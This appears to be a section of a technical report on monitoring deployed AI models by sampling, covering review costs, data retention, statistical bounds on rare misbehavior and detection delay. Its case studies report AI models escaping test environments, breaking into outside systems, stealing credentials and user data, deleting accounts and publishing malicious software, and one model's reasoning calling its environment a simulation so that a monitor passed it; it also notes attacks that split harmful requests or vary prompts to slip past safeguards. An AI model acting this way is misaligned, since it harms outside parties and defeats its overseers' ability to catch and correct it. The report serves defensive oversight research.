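If a reviewer takes ten minutes to assess a flag and costs the developer $60 an hour, each flag costs $10. At a 1% sampling rate, the 100 false alarms a day would take about 17 hours and cost $1,000, as much as having Opus 5.5 read the sample. If the monitor read everything, the developer would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. A filter that reduced the 100 daily flags to five would cut the work to less than an hour a day, but it would also remove some real cases.

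A cheaper monitor can increase the total cost if it raises more false alarms. Replacing Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Luna would save $975 a day at a 1% sampling rate. But if Luna's false alarm rate were 0.3% instead of 0.1%, reviewers would receive 200 more false alarms a day, which would cost $2,000.

Reviewers' time is likely to become a larger share of the cost. Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens for its older Claude Opus 4.1 but $4 for Opus 5.5, and the cost of people has not fallen comparably. Reviewers can also need far more than ten minutes to understand an agent's trajectory. This may be one reason Anthropic's researchers review only about 50 trajectories a week, although the company's monitors process a large volume of traffic.

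### Privacy and data retention

Monitoring reduces users' privacy even if only a program reads their conversations. Companies limit this loss partly by excluding some traffic from analysis. Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also excluded Temporary Chats, which users can choose to keep conversations out of their history. OpenAI removed account identifiers and personal information before the analysis, and the researchers published only aggregate results.

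Those rules applied to one study, and a company may monitor more of its traffic for safety. But anything it excludes adds to the traffic that goes unmonitored.

Offline monitoring also needs stored records. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies after returning them. A classifier can still check these conversations as they happen, but nobody can sample them later.

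Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required that conversations with its most capable models be stored for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes one attack that this could reveal, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. The change affects organizations that previously had Anthropic store nothing, since the company already kept conversations from its consumer plans. By November, the rule covered six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Customers can still use other models without retention.

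By default, Anthropic's staff can't read these stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the law requires it to be kept or safety systems have flagged the content. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years.

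A false alarm can therefore affect the privacy of someone who did nothing wrong. If the developer in the running example kept every flagged conversation for two years, it would hold about 73,000 harmless ones at a 1% sampling rate.

Storing every conversation for 30 days would mean keeping 300 million of them. The developer could instead choose the random 1% as conversations end and store only those, about 3 million. This would protect privacy much better, but the developer would lose most of the evidence of attacks spread over many requests. It also couldn't check the discarded conversations if it later discovered that a monitor had been switched off.

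Aggregate methods let a developer study its traffic without people reading individual conversations. Anthropic introduced one such system, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarizes conversations, leaving out personal details, and the system groups similar summaries. Analysts see descriptions only of groups above a minimum size. These can reveal an unexpected use of the model or a common failure. The minimum size protects users' privacy, but it also hides rare events. In the running example, a day's 1% sample has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case of the misbehavior, and a single case is too few to form a group.

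## What a sample proves about rare misbehavior

In 30 days, the monitor in the running example checks 3 million conversations. Suppose it flags about 3,000 of them, its usual number of false alarms, and reviewers find no real case of the misbehavior. The misbehavior may be absent or too rare for the sample to have caught it. The developer can calculate how common it could still be.

### What a clean sample rules out

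Let n be the number of conversations the monitor reads. As in a release test, the chance of no catch at all is (1 − p × r)^n. For a small p, this is almost exactly e^(−n × p × r), which falls to 5% when n × p × r reaches 3. Any higher prevalence would have produced at least one catch more than 95% of the time. With 95% confidence, therefore,

p < 3 ÷ (n × r)

In the example, the bound is 3 ÷ (3,000,000 × 0.8), or 1.25 in a million. That is too high to rule out misbehavior with a true rate of one in a million. At that rate, the monitor would catch 2.4 cases a month on average, but none in about 9% of months. To lower the bound to one in a million, it would have to read 3.75 million conversations without catching any misbehavior. A bound of 1.25 in a million also allows for up to 375 cases among the month's 300 million conversations.

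With perfect recall, the formula becomes the "rule of three" from medicine. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect, its rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want companies to use this rule for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. The rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is, because a small trial gives a high bound even if the drug is safe. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked (r in the formula) and how many patients they followed for how long (n).

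Veterinary authorities do a similar calculation before declaring a region free of a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, list four things to settle first: what counts as a case, which population the claim covers, which period it covers, and what prevalence it is meant to rule out. A developer's statement that it found no sabotage is hard to interpret without the same four details.

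These authorities usually ignore false positives because they investigate every positive test until they confirm or dismiss it. Reviewers do the same with a monitor's flags, but they and any filter can also miss real cases, so r in the formula must be the recall of the whole pipeline. With the 58% calculated earlier for a monitor, filter and reviewers together, the bound rises to 1.7 in a million.

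Without any review, the bound would be far weaker. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives the expected number of positive tests when a test makes both kinds of error. In this report's symbols, with f as the false alarm rate, it is

n × [f + (r − f) × p]

The monitor in the example would raise 3,000 false alarms and 2.4 real ones. The false alarm count varies by about 55 from month to month through chance alone, so the total number of flags would not reveal the real cases. Even if the developer knew the false alarm rate exactly and saw 3,000 flags, it could conclude only that the prevalence was below about 38 in a million.

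### When recall is lower than assumed

If the monitor's recall is really 40% instead of 80%, the correct bound is 2.5 in a million, twice the 1.25 in a million that the developer calculated. A misbehavior that occurs at the developer's figure would then go undetected in 22% of months instead of 5%.

The clean sample can't reveal this mistake, because a monitor that misses every case also produces a clean sample. Meletis and colleagues describe the same problem with surveillance in regions without the disease, where every test result is either a true negative or a false positive. Such data may show how often a test wrongly reports an infection, but not how often it misses one.

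Recall can also be lower in the field than in the laboratory. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a blood test for a viral disease of cattle. The test detected 83% of infections under experimental conditions but 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia gave 75–80%, and the report used 80% for planning. If a monitor's recall were 59% instead of 80%, the developer would need to read over a third more conversations to get the same bound.

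Planted cases give only an estimate of recall. If the monitor flags 40 of 50 planted cases, its true recall on such cases could plausibly be as low as 70%, which would raise the bound to 1.4 in a million. The recall estimate and the bound each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the developer can be only 90% confident in the result.

This adjustment accounts for chance error from using a small set of planted cases. It doesn't help if real cases are harder to recognize than planted ones. Anthropic's monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the METR tester's best strategy, so a clean sample gives no useful bound on how often that kind of misbehavior occurs.

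### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of misbehavior

A developer may also want a bound on misbehaviors that nobody has described yet. Williams and colleagues preregistered one for GPT-5.4, meaning that they committed to the method before looking at the results. They predicted that an audit of real ChatGPT traffic would find no new kind of misalignment above a certain prevalence, which they calculated as follows:

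1. An audit could easily overlook a pattern that appears once or twice. They assumed it would find any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample.
2. They allowed for at most 10 new types, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. Dividing the 5% equally gives each type 0.5%. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so this step works even if the types are related.
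3. They looked for the lowest prevalence at which a type would have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. This takes 20 expected occurrences. With only 10 expected, the type would fall short of 10 almost half the time.
4. The sample contained about 700,000 conversations, and 20 ÷ 700,000 is about 2.86 in 100,000.

The ordinary bound for a single type, with perfect recall, would have been 3 ÷ 700,000, or 0.43 in 100,000. Allowing for 10 types raises the 3 to 5.3, and also requiring 10 occurrences raises it to 20. Most of the difference therefore comes from assuming that the audit detects a pattern only after several examples.

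The result assumes that the audit never misses a type that appears 10 times, that there are no more than 10 new types, and that the conversations are independent draws. The limit on the number of types matters least, since allowing for 100 would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 in 100,000. But if the audit recognized only half of the occurrences and still needed to recognize 10, the threshold would double. The evidence for the audit's recall is its retrospective detection of calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues call limited.

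The audit found no new type of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's traffic, as OpenAI had predicted. This is almost no evidence about misbehavior as rare as that in the running example, which would have had only a 50% chance of appearing in the sample at all. To set the threshold at one in a million, OpenAI would have needed to audit 20 million conversations.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

If many types of misbehavior appear only once in a sample, that suggests other types haven't appeared at all, as with the bugs that GWP-ASan finds. Statisticians can estimate how many unseen types there are and how much of the traffic they affect.

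The Good–Turing estimate uses the types that appear exactly once, called singletons. *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) gives it as

share belonging to unseen types ≈ number of singletons ÷ sample size

*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) traces the estimator to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma code in the Second World War. I. J. Good published it in 1953 but later forgot Turing's simple demonstration of why it works. One way to see why is to remove one observation from the sample and check whether its type still appears among the rest. The type will be missing only if the observation was a singleton, the only one of its type in the sample. The share of singletons therefore approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type.

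This share is different from the number of unseen types, which could be a few fairly common ones or a great many rare ones. Chao's estimate of their number also uses the types that appear exactly twice:

unseen types ≥ (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice)

*The Rest is Silence* (2025) applies this method to music and explains that the method gives a lower bound on the expected number of unseen types. The estimated share of all types that a collection contains is therefore an upper bound. The table applies both estimates to three invented samples.

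| | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations read | 10 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Types seen once | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Types seen twice | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Share of traffic with unseen types | 2 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.2 in a million |
| Unseen types, at least | 20 | 100 | 20 |

Unseen types affect the same share of traffic in A and B, but B has at least 100 of them, so each must be very rare and the developer will discover them slowly. A and C have the same minimum number of unseen types, but those in C affect a tenth as much traffic. Both estimates cover only misbehavior the monitor can recognize, and neither measures how harmful the unseen types are.

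Chao's formula also gives a rough minimum for the number of bugs that GWP-ASan has missed. About half of the detected bugs had appeared once. Serebryany and colleagues don't report how many had appeared exactly twice, but it was at most a quarter, because a quarter had appeared between two and ten times. So for every 100 detected bugs, there are at least 50² ÷ (2 × 25), or 50, undetected ones. If only 10 in 100 had appeared twice, the minimum would be 125.

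These figures are rough because false singletons inflate them. Serebryany and colleagues suspect that hardware faults caused a small fraction of Android's crash reports, and a report that appears only once may be one of those. A bug may also appear only once because developers fixed it after the first report. In AI monitoring, a reviewer can create a false singleton by making a mistake or by describing a known failure in a new way.

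The Good–Toulmin method estimates how many new types further sampling would reveal. To estimate how many would appear if the sample doubled, it takes the number of types seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. If 20, 10, 6 and 4 types appeared one, two, three and four times, and none appeared more often, the estimate is 20 − 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 new types. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), the method can become unstable when the sample more than doubles. For a tripled sample, the method multiplies the same four counts by 2, 4, 8 and 16, which gives 40 − 40 + 48 − 64 = −16 new types, an impossible result.

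### Checking the results every day

The 95% in an ordinary confidence interval applies to a single calculation made at a time fixed in advance. But a live monitor produces new results every day, and a developer will want to look at them.

Suppose the true prevalence is exactly 1.25 in a million, so that the monitor catches a case every ten days on average. Each morning, the developer checks the last 30 days and, if the monitor caught nothing, announces that the prevalence is below 1.25 in a million. The chance of catching nothing in any given 30 days is only 5%, but the chance that this happens at least once in a year is about 85%, so the developer will probably make a false announcement within the year.

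One fix is to divide the 5% among the planned checks, as Williams and colleagues divided it among possible types. The bound from a clean month then rises from 1.25 to 2.3 in a million with 12 separate monthly checks, and to 3.7 in a million with 365 daily checks of the last 30 days. This method requires a fixed number of checks, and with daily checks it gives a looser bound than necessary because each check uses almost the same data as the day before.

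A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however long the series continues. With ordinary 95% intervals, the 95% chance applies only to each interval separately. A confidence sequence therefore lets an analyst calculate the interval continuously and decide when to stop based on the data, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains.

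One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a series of bets against each possible rate. Each series starts with $1 and uses odds that would be fair if that rate were the true one. If the rate is true, the money has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, no matter how long the betting continues. The developer discards every rate against which the money has reached $20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

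The rule of three is a simple case of this. If the developer bets everything on the monitor catching nothing, the $1 grows to e^(n × p × r) dollars while the sample stays clean, and reaches $20 when n × p × r is about 3. The developer can therefore safely check the ordinary bound every day, as long as the count starts from a date fixed in advance. The false announcements came from restarting the count after each catch.

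That bet would lose everything at the first catch, so practical methods bet more cautiously. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) develops intervals that keep narrowing as data accumulate and whose guarantee holds for samples of any size. *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (2021) adds approximate versions that apply more widely, including to averages that change over time. The approximations need plenty of data, so the exact 2018 intervals are a better choice for a developer with only two or three catches.

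### Clustered users and changing traffic

A few users may account for most cases of a misbehavior, for example because they share an unusual way of writing prompts. The bound still holds if the developer draws conversations one at a time. If the month's traffic contains 375 cases, each has a 0.8% chance of being both read and flagged. The chance of missing all of them is 0.992^375, or about 5%, whether they come from 375 users or from three. But this calculation assumes that the monitor misses each case independently. If it misses one case because of a user's style, it will probably miss that user's other cases too.

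Clustering matters much more if the developer samples whole accounts, because conversations from the same account tend to be alike. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* measures the loss of information with the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of observations from each group, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the sample size by D gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. In one worked example, a survey visits all 75 households in each chosen village to see whether they still use a donated stove. With a ρ of 0.2, D is 15.8, so the survey needs almost 16 times as many households as one that chose them independently.

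If the monitor in the running example read accounts with 100 conversations each, a ρ of 0.05 would give a D of about 6. The month's 3 million conversations would then count as about 500,000 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 7.4 in a million. Nobody knows the right ρ for a misbehavior that has never appeared, so it may be safer to count accounts instead. If the monitor reads 30,000 accounts and finds nothing, and it would flag 80% of affected accounts, then probably fewer than 1 in 8,000 accounts are affected.

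Any bound also describes an average over the period of the sample. If a month's sample contains no misbehavior, the misbehavior could still have appeared on the last day at a rate of up to 37.5 in a million, because that averages to the bound of 1.25 in a million over 30 days. Such changes are realistic, since Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the typical category of misbehavior in ChatGPT varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the instructions OpenAI gives the model may explain some of this variation.

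Veterinary authorities estimate the chance that an infection has entered the region since the last round of tests, and gradually give old results less weight. A developer could similarly discount earlier results after updating a model or its tools, because a clean record from the previous version is relevant to the new one only if the two behave alike.

### Detection in proportion to the sampling rate

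The bound also assumes that sampling 1% of the traffic gives the monitor a 1% chance of reading each case. This assumption can fail when detecting a problem requires seeing more than one event. A data race, for example, is a bug in which two threads access the same memory without proper coordination and at least one of them writes to it. A tool has to observe both accesses to detect the race, so if it checks a random 3% of accesses, it will observe both only 0.09% of the time.

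*PACER* (Bond, Coons and McKinley, 2010) solved this by sampling periods of time. During a sampling period, it records every access. When the period ends, it keeps tracking the recorded accesses for as long as they could still be part of a race it would report. It can therefore detect a race if the first of the two accesses falls in a sampling period, even if the second does not. The probability of this equals the sampling rate. A race that occurs in 2% of runs, sampled at 1%, should produce one report in every 5,000 runs on average.

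Bond and colleagues proved this guarantee mathematically, but they tested it only on races that occurred in at least half of fully checked runs, because testing rarer ones would have taken too many trials. Detection rates were generally close to the sampling rate, but at a 1% sampling rate the detector never found one of the races in Eclipse, a programming tool.

LiteRace, another race detector, concentrates its checks on code that seldom runs, where its designers expected most bugs. In a comparison with PACER, it found many races more often than its overall sampling rate would suggest, but in 500 runs of Eclipse it never reported four of the 27 races studied. Its chance of detecting a race between two pieces of frequently run code could fall to about one in a million. A clean result from LiteRace is therefore little evidence that such races are absent, whereas one from PACER limits how often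 any race can be occurring.

The same problem arises when someone splits a harmful request between two conversations. A monitor that reads a random 1% of conversations has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reading both. If the developer kept reading an account's conversations for a while after sampling one of them, the chance would rise to about 1 in 100. The monitor would still have to recognize the harmful request from its two parts.

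### The limit on proving reliability by observation

Some failures are so serious that even one in a million is too many. Engineers have long faced this problem with aircraft software, which is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a period without failures can justify.

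They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. Their first observer knows nothing about the software and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of seeing no failure in the next t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For that chance to cover a billion hours, the program must first run for a billion hours without failing, which takes about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total number of hours needed.

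In the running example, if a monitor with 80% recall catches nothing in a month's sample, that is equivalent to 2.4 million conversations known to be free of the misbehavior, or less than six hours of traffic. The chance that the next day's 10 million conversations contain no case is then 2.4 ÷ 12.4, or 19%. If the monitor had checked all of the month's traffic and caught nothing, the chance would be 96%.

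Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point. But an observer who starts with more confidence gets most of their final confidence from that prior belief. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million more. Even in the most favorable case they show, the observer must have believed before seeing any evidence that the program had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. For an AI model, such a belief would need support from other evidence, such as release tests.

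Another solution is to design a system so that its safety doesn't depend on near-perfect software. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, engineers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also relied on separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a developer could limit what an agent can delete instead of trying to prove from a sample that it will never delete the wrong thing.

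Almost 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible. But as tests grow longer, more of the remaining doubt concerns the test oracle, which decides whether the software behaved correctly. In sampled monitoring, the oracle is the monitor and its reviewers. If there is a 5% chance that they can't recognize a particular misbehavior at all, a clean record can't reduce that 5%, even if the monitor reads every conversation.

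## How long detection takes and how much passes first

Even a monitor that can recognize a misbehavior may take weeks to find it, and users keep encountering it in the meantime. Detection delay, the time from the first occurrence to discovery, depends on four steps. First, the random sample has to include a case that the monitor will flag. The monitor then has to process the record, which may happen hours after the conversation ends. Next, a reviewer has to reach the flag in the queue. Finally, someone has to realize that the case is part of a pattern and not a one-off mistake.

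### Waiting for the first catch

Each time the misbehavior occurs, the monitor catches it with probability q × r. Let m be the average number of cases up to and including the first catch. One case always has to happen. If the monitor misses it, which has probability 1 − q × r, the wait starts again with the same average m. So m = 1 + (1 − q × r) × m, which gives

m = 1 ÷ (q × r)

In the running example, the average wait for the first catch is 1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8), or 125 cases, which takes 12.5 days at ten cases a day. Half the time, the first catch comes within nine days. To be 95% certain of one, the developer has to allow about 37 days, because the chance of missing 373 cases in a row is 0.992^373, or 5%.

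| Sampling rate | Average cases up to the first catch | Average wait | Wait for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| 10% | 12.5 | 30 hours | 4 days |
| 1% | 125 | 12.5 days | 37 days |
| 0.02% | 6,250 | 625 days | 5 years |

The number of times a new failure typically happens before the monitor catches it depends only on the monitor's recall and the sampling rate the developer chooses. If the misbehavior were a hundred times as common, the monitor would catch it in three hours on average instead of 12.5 days, but it would still have happened about 125 times.

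New models often bring new failures, so it makes sense to sample more heavily just after a release. In the example, raising the sampling rate from 1% to 10% increases the monitor's chance of catching at least one case in the first week from 43% to 99.6%. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the monitor, the higher rate would cost an extra $9,000 a day in computing, and reviewers would have to sort through 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 100.

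The chance of catching a harm that happens only once is q × r, or 0.8%. If the misbehavior happened 1,000 times in one hour, the monitor would almost certainly catch at least one case, but the hour might well be over before a reviewer read the flag.

### From a flag to a finding

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. A developer that runs its monitor once a night adds an average delay of half a day. For long agent tasks, the wait for the session to end may matter more, since a monitor that reads only finished sessions can't flag anything while the agent is still working.

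Human review can add much more delay if flags arrive faster than reviewers can read them. If the monitor in the example raises 100 flags a day and reviewers read 90, then after 100 days 1,000 flags are waiting, and a new one waits 11 days unless reviewers take the most serious flags first. A filter shortens the queue, but at the 58% recall calculated earlier for the whole pipeline, the average number of cases up to the first confirmed one rises from 125 to 174.

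The wait grows in proportion to the number of cases reviewers need to recognize a pattern. If they dismiss the first two cases as isolated mistakes and investigate only after the third, the misbehavior will have occurred about 520 times over 52 days. OpenAI's researchers assumed they would need ten cases to recognize a new kind of misbehavior in their audit of ChatGPT traffic. At the rates in this example, confirming ten cases would take nearly six months.

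### Noticing that a known problem is getting worse

Developers already know about many kinds of misbehavior and tolerate them at a low rate. They need to notice when that rate rises, and a single flag isn't enough to show that.

The simplest method, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories, sounds an alarm when the latest measurement crosses a fixed limit. It ignores earlier measurements, so it is slow to detect small changes. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe a better method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

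1. Choose the normal rate of flags and a raised rate worth detecting.
2. For each record, divide the probability of its result (flag or no flag) at the raised rate by the probability at the normal rate, and take the natural logarithm.
3. Add this number to the total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Sound the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose the monitor normally flags 1 record in 10,000 for some kind of misbehavior, and the rate rises to 3 in 10,000. Each flag adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the total, because a flag is three times as likely at the raised rate. Each record without a flag subtracts about 0.0002. On a normal day with 100,000 records, ten flags add 11 and the other records subtract 20, so the total stays near zero. After the rise, 30 flags add 33 and the other records still subtract 20, so the total climbs by about 13 a day.

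The threshold depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. If α is the number allowed per record, a threshold of log(1/α) is always high enough. One false alarm a year at 100,000 records a day is one in 36.5 million records, which gives a threshold of 17.4. The delay is then approximately

records until the alarm ≈ log(1/α) ÷ D

where D is the average amount that each record adds to the total after the change. Here D is about 0.00013, so the alarm comes after about 134,000 records, or 1.3 days. If the monitor reads only 2,000 records a day, the threshold falls to 13.5, but the total climbs by just 0.26 a day. The alarm then takes about 52 days.

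In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) judged each such rule by its average delay under the worst combination of when the change happens and what results came before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the total is at zero, because a higher total is already closer to raising the alarm. Lorden proved that, as the limit on false alarms gets stricter, no other rule can shorten the worst-case delay by more than a negligible fraction. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure.

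At high volume, a stricter limit on false alarms delays detection only slightly. Allowing one false alarm every ten years instead of one a year raises the threshold by 2.3, which adds about four hours to the delay at 100,000 records a day.

The delays in this example could be much shorter. When flags are so rare, the standard threshold is far stricter than the developer asked for, and would give less than one false alarm in a thousand years. If the developer used simulations to find a threshold that gives the requested one false alarm a year, the delays would fall to about half a day and 13 days. A rule that checked each day's 2,000 records separately and sounded the alarm at three flags would take about 43 days. Lowering that limit to two flags would produce a false alarm every two months.

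CUSUM works best if the developer chooses a sensible raised rate. With the settings above, the total climbs only if the flag rate goes above about 1.8 in 10,000, so a lasting rise to 1.5 could go unnoticed for a long time. The method can also detect harmless changes in the flag rate, such as those caused by a new group of users or an update to the monitor.

For the misbehavior in the running example, the total would have to count confirmed cases instead of flags. If the misbehavior became three times as common, the monitor would raise only 0.16 more real flags a day, too few to notice among 100 false ones. A running total of confirmed cases would reveal the rise in about three and a half weeks, assuming one false alarm a year and reviewers who recognize every real case.

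### The incident that took more than six months to find

Detection can take much longer when nobody is looking for the problem, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was doing an exercise that required it to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. It accidentally made the machine unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a configuration mistake kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times.

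The model then found an open route to the internet and got into an outside party's machine. There it found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. Anthropic discovered this in August.

Most of the delay came before anyone began to search, because Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. It began investigating in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The first search missed the set of transcripts containing the January incident. Staff found that set only while gathering material for METR, which was to investigate independently. The scan of 481 million transcripts came after that.

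Anthropic could search so far back only because it had kept the transcripts, but the searches came far too late to protect the outside party. Slow detection also delays any legal duty to report. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report incidents, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, begin only when a company knows about one.

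To see whether better monitors would have found the incidents sooner, Anthropic ran the other three through two of its current systems. One was its offline monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, together with the filter. The other was auto mode, a check in its coding product Claude Code that evaluates each proposed action and can block it.

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
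| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions, and would probably have missed the incident | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused | Would have blocked 7% |

Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the offline monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Having the monitor read every transcript would therefore not have been enough to find this incident. When a monitor's recall (r) is close to zero, 1 ÷ (q × r) is very large even if q is 100%.

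The Opus 4.7 incident shows how quickly damage can happen. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found a real company with a nearly identical name. Within 50 more actions it had downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users, and within 100 it had deleted a user's account. An offline monitor with perfect recall would have flagged the run only after the model had taken the data.

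### Three faults that release checks missed

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its replies worse. They appeared after the models' release, so pre-release tests couldn't have found them, and Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't detect them either. The dates and shares in the table come mainly from McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), written for Anthropic.

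| Fault | Began | What it affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent requests to the wrong servers | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on August 31 | September 4 |
| A wrong setting corrupted replies, for example by putting Thai characters into English text | August 25 | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most likely next word | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

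About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server, so a minority of users had much worse service than the overall figures suggest.

The first fault lasted a month because it was hard to recognize. It was common enough to appear in a sample. In the running example, a fault that affected 0.8% of conversations would appear in 800 of the 100,000 that the monitor reads each day. But Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a degraded reply can look much like an ordinary one, and Anthropic's evaluations weren't sensitive enough to tell them apart. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and together they looked like random variation. Privacy controls, which limit engineers' access to conversations, made the faults harder to reproduce.

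Complaints jumped on August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests sent more of them to the wrong servers. McAllister reports that the company had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, detailed reports from users helped identify the faults.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also added a test for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and thought Anthropic was simply relying more heavily on evaluations. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, which a narrow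 test might have exposed. But the first fault grew from 0.8% to 16% because of a change elsewhere in the system, and only a check on live traffic would have measured that increase.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026. They lasted 34, 15 and 4 days before Anthropic reversed or fixed them. The second was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed it. Complaints began in early March, but at first the company couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

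Both cases are good reasons to keep a separate running total for each model, platform and software version. If a fault triples the complaint rate in a group that supplies 5% of the traffic, the overall rate rises by only 10%. But separate totals produce more false alarms, so the developer would have to raise each threshold slightly.

### Which harms can wait

A developer can estimate the total harm a misbehavior does before it is discovered by multiplying the harm of one case by the number of cases up to that point. If each case wastes $20 of a user's time, the 125 cases up to the first catch in the running example cost users $2,500. If each case destroys $20,000 worth of work, they cost $2.5 million. A developer can therefore leave invented citations, calculator hacking and slightly worse replies for a sampled monitor to catch, but not the deletion of customers' files.

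Some harms that seem too serious to monitor by sampling become tolerable if the developer makes them reversible. Suppose that users have 40 days to recover any file an agent deletes. The monitor in the example would then have about a 96% chance of catching a case while even the first victim could still get their files back. Reviewers would need to act promptly, and the developer would need records of whose files the agent had deleted.

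Other harms can't be undone, such as the theft of data or the release of dangerous instructions. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and it used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. To prevent such harms, the developer needs a check that runs before the action and can block it. A blocking check with 80% recall that covers all traffic would prevent a one-time harm 80% of the time. The offline monitor in the example would detect the same harm 0.8% of the time, and only after it had happened.

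Anthropic reports that, in its own evaluations, the blocking monitors it introduced after the four incidents reliably catch the behavior seen in those incidents. The test is necessary but fairly easy, because the company built the monitors with those incidents in mind.

Blocking everything suspicious would interrupt too much legitimate work. Anthropic doesn't use auto mode or its ordinary cybersecurity classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much. When it tried the classifiers on the incident transcripts, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. The classifiers would have stopped the incidents, but they would also have stopped the legitimate tests.

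A developer can avoid many of these interruptions by applying the blocking check only to actions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing software, sending money or permanently deleting data. If 2% of the conversations in the running example involved such an action, a check with the same 0.1% false alarm rate would wrongly interrupt about 200 conversations a day instead of 10,000. The developer could leave the other 98% to the sampled monitor.

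## When users or models adapt to the monitor

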